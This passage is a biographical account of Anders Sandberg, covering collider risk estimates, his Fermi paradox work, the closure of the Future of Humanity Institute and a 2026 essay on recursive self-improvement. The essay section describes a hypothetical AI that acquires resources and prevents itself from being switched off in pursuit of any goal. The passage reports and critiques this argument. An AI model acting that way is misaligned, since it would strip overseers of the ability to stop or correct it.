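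A safety analysis for an earlier particle collider in the United States estimated the risk from strange matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis relied on about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error per step would add up to a 0.3% chance of a mistake. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only on planets that have survived, however dangerous the universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and calculated an even lower risk.

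Ord and colleagues anticipated the objection that an unknown error could just as easily mean the true risk is smaller. That is correct for ordinary probabilities, but when an estimate is already close to zero, correcting almost any error would raise it. They also answered the objection that their own paper could be wrong, arguing that even a reader who gives it a 10% chance of being right should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

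The result depends heavily on $P(X \mid \neg A)$, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it. A collider may be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed. If the risk after a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be two in a billion, only twice the published figure. The formula gives good reason to distrust a tiny estimate, but calculating a better one still requires a guess at $P(X \mid \neg A)$.

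The practical remedy is to use several independent arguments. If two of them each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised the latest study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. The study argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. It also argued that if they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous ones. If both claims were wrong, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues still wanted further analysis before the collider started, because every future generation was at stake.

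### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

Ten years later, Sandberg and Ord applied a similar distrust of confident numbers to extraterrestrial life. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that a galaxy with so many stars should contain other civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. The expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy:

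$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

The factors in the Drake equation are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology appears, and the number of years a detectable civilization lasts. People normally insert a best guess for each factor and multiply. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this method creates the paradox. Sandberg reviewed the literature and ran the simulations. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had joined FHI in 2011.

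"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" includes a toy example that multiplies nine factors to estimate the chance of intelligent life per star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of finding none is $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

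The average number of civilizations is still 100 in the second calculation, but a few draws with many high factors produce very crowded galaxies and pull the average up. Half of the draws give fewer than about nine civilizations, and a handful of low factors is enough to leave the galaxy empty. Multiplying best guesses gives the same average but doesn't show how often the galaxy is empty.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first drew each factor at random from values that other scientists had published. The average was 53 million civilizations per galaxy, but there was a 30% chance of fewer than one, which they treated as the chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way. The chance of being alone in the observable universe was 10%.

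They then made their own estimates, with much more uncertainty about the origin of life. Life may have required large molecules to assemble by chance, which becomes exponentially harder as the molecules get larger, so even modest uncertainty about the chemistry makes the rate extremely uncertain. They gave the rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, centred on a generous estimate of one origin of life per habitable planet. This raised the probability that we are alone to 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

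Those figures do not account for the absence of any sign of other civilizations. Searching a thousand stars without finding a signal raises the 52% figure only to 53%, because most civilizations would be too far away to detect. If interstellar settlement is feasible, its absence is much stronger evidence and raises the figure to 99.6%. The corresponding range for the observable universe is 39% to 85%.

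The result also implies that the lack of any sign of other civilizations is little reason to expect human extinction, unless scientists find that life begins easily. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that some step between dead matter and a civilization that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. If that step lies ahead, humanity will probably fail to take it. But seeing no other civilizations lowers the estimates of the most uncertain factors most, and the origin of life is by far the most uncertain. In these calculations, the typical estimate for the origin of life falls by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, while the estimate for how long civilizations last falls by less than half.

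Calculations of this kind usually treat the factors as independent. Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel had shown that enough correlation between the factors can affect Hanson's argument. For example, life might spread from one planet to its neighbours, or a gamma-ray burst might sterilize many planets at once. Sandberg and colleagues modelled these two cases and found only a modest effect, though this does not rule out other correlations.

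Their figure of 50 orders of magnitude is also open to challenge, because it is a judgement and the more dramatic results depend on it. But the 30% chance derived from published guesses does not depend on it, and that is enough to make an empty galaxy unsurprising.

### Other collaborations and Grand Futures

Sandberg, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković described the "anthropic shadow", the tendency of the historical record to understate catastrophes that would have left nobody to study them. With Bostrom and the philosopher Thomas Douglas, Sandberg analysed the "unilateralist's curse": if ten well-meaning laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish something dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. He and Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at FHI, studied how a civilization could spread between galaxies. That possibility makes the Fermi paradox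 harder to explain because visitors could have come from much farther away.

In FHI's last years Sandberg expanded this work into a programme called Grand Futures. He wanted to use physics, game theory and other disciplines to work out the limits of what any civilization could achieve, and to estimate how far humanity is from them. He needed cosmology for some of the questions, such as how much matter a civilization could reach and whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the very long run. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković had suggested in an earlier paper that advanced civilizations might be lying dormant until the universe cools, when each unit of energy would allow more computation.

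FHI researchers had also asked whether anything could survive forever by keeping backups, and found that the number of copies can grow slowly. Suppose each copy has an independent 10% chance of destruction every year, and the survivors replace any losses. With three copies, the chance of losing all of them in a given year is one in a thousand. If the owners add two copies each time the project's age grows tenfold, the risk of losing every copy is about 0.9% in the first nine years, about 0.09% in the next ninety, and so on. The total never exceeds 1%, however long the project lasts. The assumption of independence is weak, since a single disaster might destroy every copy.

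Sandberg planned to present most of the programme's results in a book, also called *Grand Futures*, which was still unpublished in April 2024.

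## The closure of FHI and the return to Stockholm, 2024 to 2026

In the years just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and more money than it could spend. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became its most important funder, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg writes in his final report on the institute that the second grant was backed by what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and that much of it remained unspent. The faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring, and in 2020 it froze hiring and fundraising.

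### How the institute closed

The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and says FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions. The institute was unusually vulnerable to a freeze because it hired people for two or three years at a time and offered extensions to only about 30% of them. If 40 people had three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, about 13 contracts would end each year, and at that renewal rate about nine people would leave. The AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, also left in 2021 to become an independent organization. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

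Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the university intended the freeze and other restrictions to stifle their work. They had complained for years about slow administration. One administrator invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered philanthropic money to extend it worldwide, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers.

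The university, in turn, criticized FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These were small matters, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which Oxford disliked. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

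In January 2023 Sandberg posted an apology on Twitter on Bostrom's behalf for an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. The email asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and contained a racial slur. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. According to Ough, it also refused to discuss FHI's future with the remaining staff, saying this was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

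Senior staff considered several ways to save the institute, including a separate chief executive, a move to the Faculty of Physics and leaving Oxford altogether. None of these worked. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One FHI researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who wanted his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

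The university has said very little about why it closed FHI. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, a spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. The university told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for research. Bostrom says officials told him the reason was that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had played a part, and they said it had not.

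The dates partly support that answer. The freeze began about two years before the email became public, so the scandal cannot have started the decline, although it left FHI without its director for more than half of its last full year and may have made a rescue harder. It also strengthened the institute's critics. The philosopher Émile Torres, who had found the email, treated it as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Cherwell quotes Torres calling FHI's work a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids". The university did not mention this criticism in either of its statements.

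A clash of working habits explains more. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Three days after the closure, Olle Häggström, Sandberg's friend and co-author, suggested that people who believe they are reducing the risk of human extinction can find academic rituals so unimportant that they stop observing them, and that their relations with the rest of the university eventually collapse. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on comparably large questions in the same faculty, was more conventionally academic and outlasted FHI. So the faculty could tolerate the subject, but it seems to have had much more trouble with the way FHI worked. Without the faculty's own account, it is hard to say how much the faculty was to blame.

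### Sandberg's lessons from FHI

Sandberg calls his report an epitaph and admits that it is neither complete nor unbiased. He blames FHI's troubles in its last years on "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also says FHI made three mistakes. It put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. It seriously misjudged how other parts of the university would receive some of its messages, and he thinks it needed friendly local "translators". It also kept too much of its early informal structure as it grew.

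Sandberg emphasizes patience most among FHI's strengths. Its researchers wrote about subjects before they became fashionable and stayed with them long enough to build a body of work. He concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. He also credits the mix of disciplines, and administrators who understood the research and often took part in it.

Some of the habits Sandberg recommends to anyone starting another FHI also contributed to its closure. He writes that the institute gave little weight to organizational politics, credentials and mainstream acceptance. This freed people to think about odd questions but left FHI with few allies when it needed them. Short contracts let it take chances on people who might not work out, but sacrificed the stability that he says long-term research needs. He partly recognizes these problems, advising successors to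 shield researchers from bureaucracy without ignoring institutional politics. It may be easier to do both outside a large university. The AI governance team did well after it left.

Sandberg was sad to see FHI close and thought it could have achieved far more. But he took some comfort in knowing that it had not outlived its purpose and gone on using resources just to sustain itself.

### Mimir and PRESCIENT

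While Sandberg was still at Oxford, his profile at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, already listed him as a research associate of IFFS in Stockholm. IFFS is a nonprofit research foundation established in 1973, and its staff come mostly from the social sciences and philosophy.

After FHI closed, Ough reported that Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center at the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS), which studied the long-term future of civilization. According to the institute's *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*, Effective Giving funded the center's project, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Its subjects included the management of outer space, social collapse, and personal identity in emulated minds, all close to Sandberg's work at FHI. The philosopher Karim Jebari led it first, followed by Joe Roussos, who works on decision theory. Other members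 included the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius, who directs IFFS, and Orri Stefánsson.

Interviewers still introduce Sandberg as a Mimir researcher, but that description is probably out of date. Jebari writes in his staff profile, *Karim Jebari*, that he "recently led" the project, though he is still developing a board game under its name to teach policymakers about its findings. In 2025 Sandberg also had a grant from the Sätila Foundation for a project of his own. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The technology futures and limits project* names him as principal investigator and describes a plan to study the fundamental limits of technology through mathematical models and case studies of AI and whole brain emulation. His book *Grand Futures*, which Ough expected to appear soon, covers a similar subject. In 2026 he gave a talk at a Foresight Institute event on how fast a civilization could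 build a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy.

His current work at IFFS includes a new centre called PRESCIENT, which aims to predict the social effects of new technologies before they are widely adopted. The Institute for Futures Studies' *PRESCIENT* names Arrhenius and the sociologist Pontus Strimling as its leaders. It lists Sandberg among 16 other researchers, including Jebari, Roussos and Stefánsson, and gives his field as computer science but no job title. Social scientists are to forecast effects on jobs, inequality and the like, philosophers are to judge which outcomes would be acceptable, and engineers are to build tools that governments can test. Most of the money is supposed to come from long-term grants, as Sandberg recommended after FHI.

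### What recursive self-improvement means

On 16 November 2026 the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences published Sandberg's essay *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race is defining our future"). In it he explains recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. If AI can do whatever people can do, it should also be able to program AI. The mathematician I. J. Good drew this conclusion in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". For decades few people outside futurism took the idea seriously, because AI could hardly write simple programs.

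A small calculation shows when improvement would become explosive. Suppose the first generation of AI takes a time $T$ to build, and each later generation takes a fraction $r$ of the time the previous one took. If $r$ is less than 1, the total time for any number of generations stays below

$$T + rT + r^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-r}$$

With $T$ at 12 months and $r$ at 0.5, an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. With $r$ at 0.9 they would take ten years, and with $r$ at 1 or more there is no explosion. $r$ is below 1 only if AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. If a new generation doubles the speed of research but its successor needs three times as much research, $r$ is 1.5 and progress slows. Physical limits would eventually end the series, but a great deal could happen before then.

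Sandberg uses figures from the AI company Anthropic, which he considers more open than its competitors. AI led 1% of Anthropic's research projects in January 2026 and 26% in August. He warns that this does not mean the results are massively better, since it is easy to write too much code, or inefficient code. He is more impressed that a company can start extra AI researchers in the cloud cheaply and quickly, without searching for candidates. He also cites a report that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. This measure is closer to what matters for $r$, though extra computing power could explain some of the speedup.

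### Why he thinks it is dangerous

In the essay, Sandberg recalls taking part in discussions among futurists in the 1990s and later at FHI, where people came to see recursive self-improvement as extremely dangerous.

1. An AI could have almost any goal and pursue it with great energy and intelligence.
2. Whatever the goal, it usually helps to acquire resources, avoid being stopped and preserve oneself.
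3. More intelligent systems can affect the world on a larger scale.
4. Most goals, taken far enough, are very harmful to humanity.

An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, for example, would have a reason to acquire more computers and to prevent anyone from switching it off. It could compete with people for electricity and land without being hostile to them.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what an AI could want to what it probably will want. Developers train their systems to be useful and to accept limits rather than choosing goals at random, and an AI that stops once it has done enough never reaches the fourth step. So the argument shows that a capable AI with badly chosen goals would be dangerous, but it does not establish how likely developers are to produce one.

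Sandberg's answer is mostly about speed and competition. Recursive self-improvement shortens the time between people easily outwitting AI and AI becoming far more capable than people, which leaves less time to find mistakes. It also raises the prospect that the winner takes everything. Companies and governments that think they must win to keep control of their own future have a strong reason to hurry, even if that means neglecting safety. He considers this one of the more likely global catastrophes that AI could cause.

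He adds that the risks do not depend on superintelligence being close, because AI already extends what people can do, including those who want to do harm. His examples include the jihadist group Boko Haram, hackers and authoritarian states. He also says that AI-generated viruses have been shown to work.

The essay's introduction urges Swedish decision-makers to take the warnings of AI company leaders seriously and plan for a radically different world. Sandberg thinks politicians and financiers have been slow to do so because they assume that nobody in business means what they say, and so they look for an ulterior motive when someone warns that their own product is dangerous. In his view, "Brussels is still asleep", while Washington and Beijing are beginning to see that the AI companies really are trying to build superintelligence.

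### Is he an optimist?

Two months earlier Sandberg had appeared on IT-säkerhetspodden, a Swedish podcast about computer security, and the introduction to the episode, *#336* (2026), gives a very different impression. The host, Erik Zalitis, writes that many people are worried about AI but Sandberg is not, and that Sandberg sees the problems as solvable and the future as full of potential. Zalitis also says listeners will learn why they need not fear Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

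Some of the apparent conflict comes from films. Early in the conversation, Sandberg cites Fred Polak, who argued in the 1950s that societies think about the future through a stock of familiar images. When someone mentions AI risk, everybody pictures the Terminator's metal skeleton, which Sandberg does not consider a very good description of the problem. His rejection of that image is compatible with the essay, because the danger it describes requires neither robots nor hatred of humans.

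Calling a problem solvable is also consistent with warning that people may fail to solve it in time. The final report on FHI ends similarly, with the hope for a bright future and a promise that if it is not bright, "we will change it". But Sandberg does seem worried in the essay. A company in a race may skip a safety measure that it knows how to carry out, so someone has to change the incentives as well as find technical solutions. His optimism does not seem to rest on trusting the people in charge. On the podcast he joked that he keeps a mental list of the billionaires he has met who are Bond villains, though he added that there are good ones too.

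### Autonomy in a world where AI works

Sandberg has been interested for several years in a problem that would remain even if AI were safe. While at FHI he was a project manager for Stockholm University's *Law, Singletons, and Leviathan*, which studied what would happen to legal values if a computer could run an economy better than free markets do. A singleton, in Bostrom's usage, is a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, and Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. Sandberg seems to have continued this work in "Law, Liberty and Leviathan", the title of a later talk and of a project he has mentioned in interviews.

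In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, Sandberg starts from the idea that laws, markets and even queues help people cooperate when nobody can work out the best arrangement alone. A market, for instance, combines the choices of millions of people who each know their own needs and circumstances. These institutions extend human thinking, as software can. But the institutions depend on people's independent decisions, and an AI that coordinated everything better might not need those decisions, which would make individual autonomy optional rather than essential. He asks whether people can have the benefits of much better coordination and still keep "a liveable niche for humanity".

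How serious this is depends on why freedom matters. If it matters because it makes societies rich, a sufficiently good planner would remove the reason for it. The Stockholm project called this conclusion "seemingly unattractive". Sandberg's 2001 case for morphological freedom would still partly hold. Its appeal to survival would matter less if machines provided for everyone, but its appeal to the search for happiness would remain. An AI could make that search much easier, but it could not do all of it for people, and if it settled the answer in advance, they would lose the freedom Sandberg was defending.
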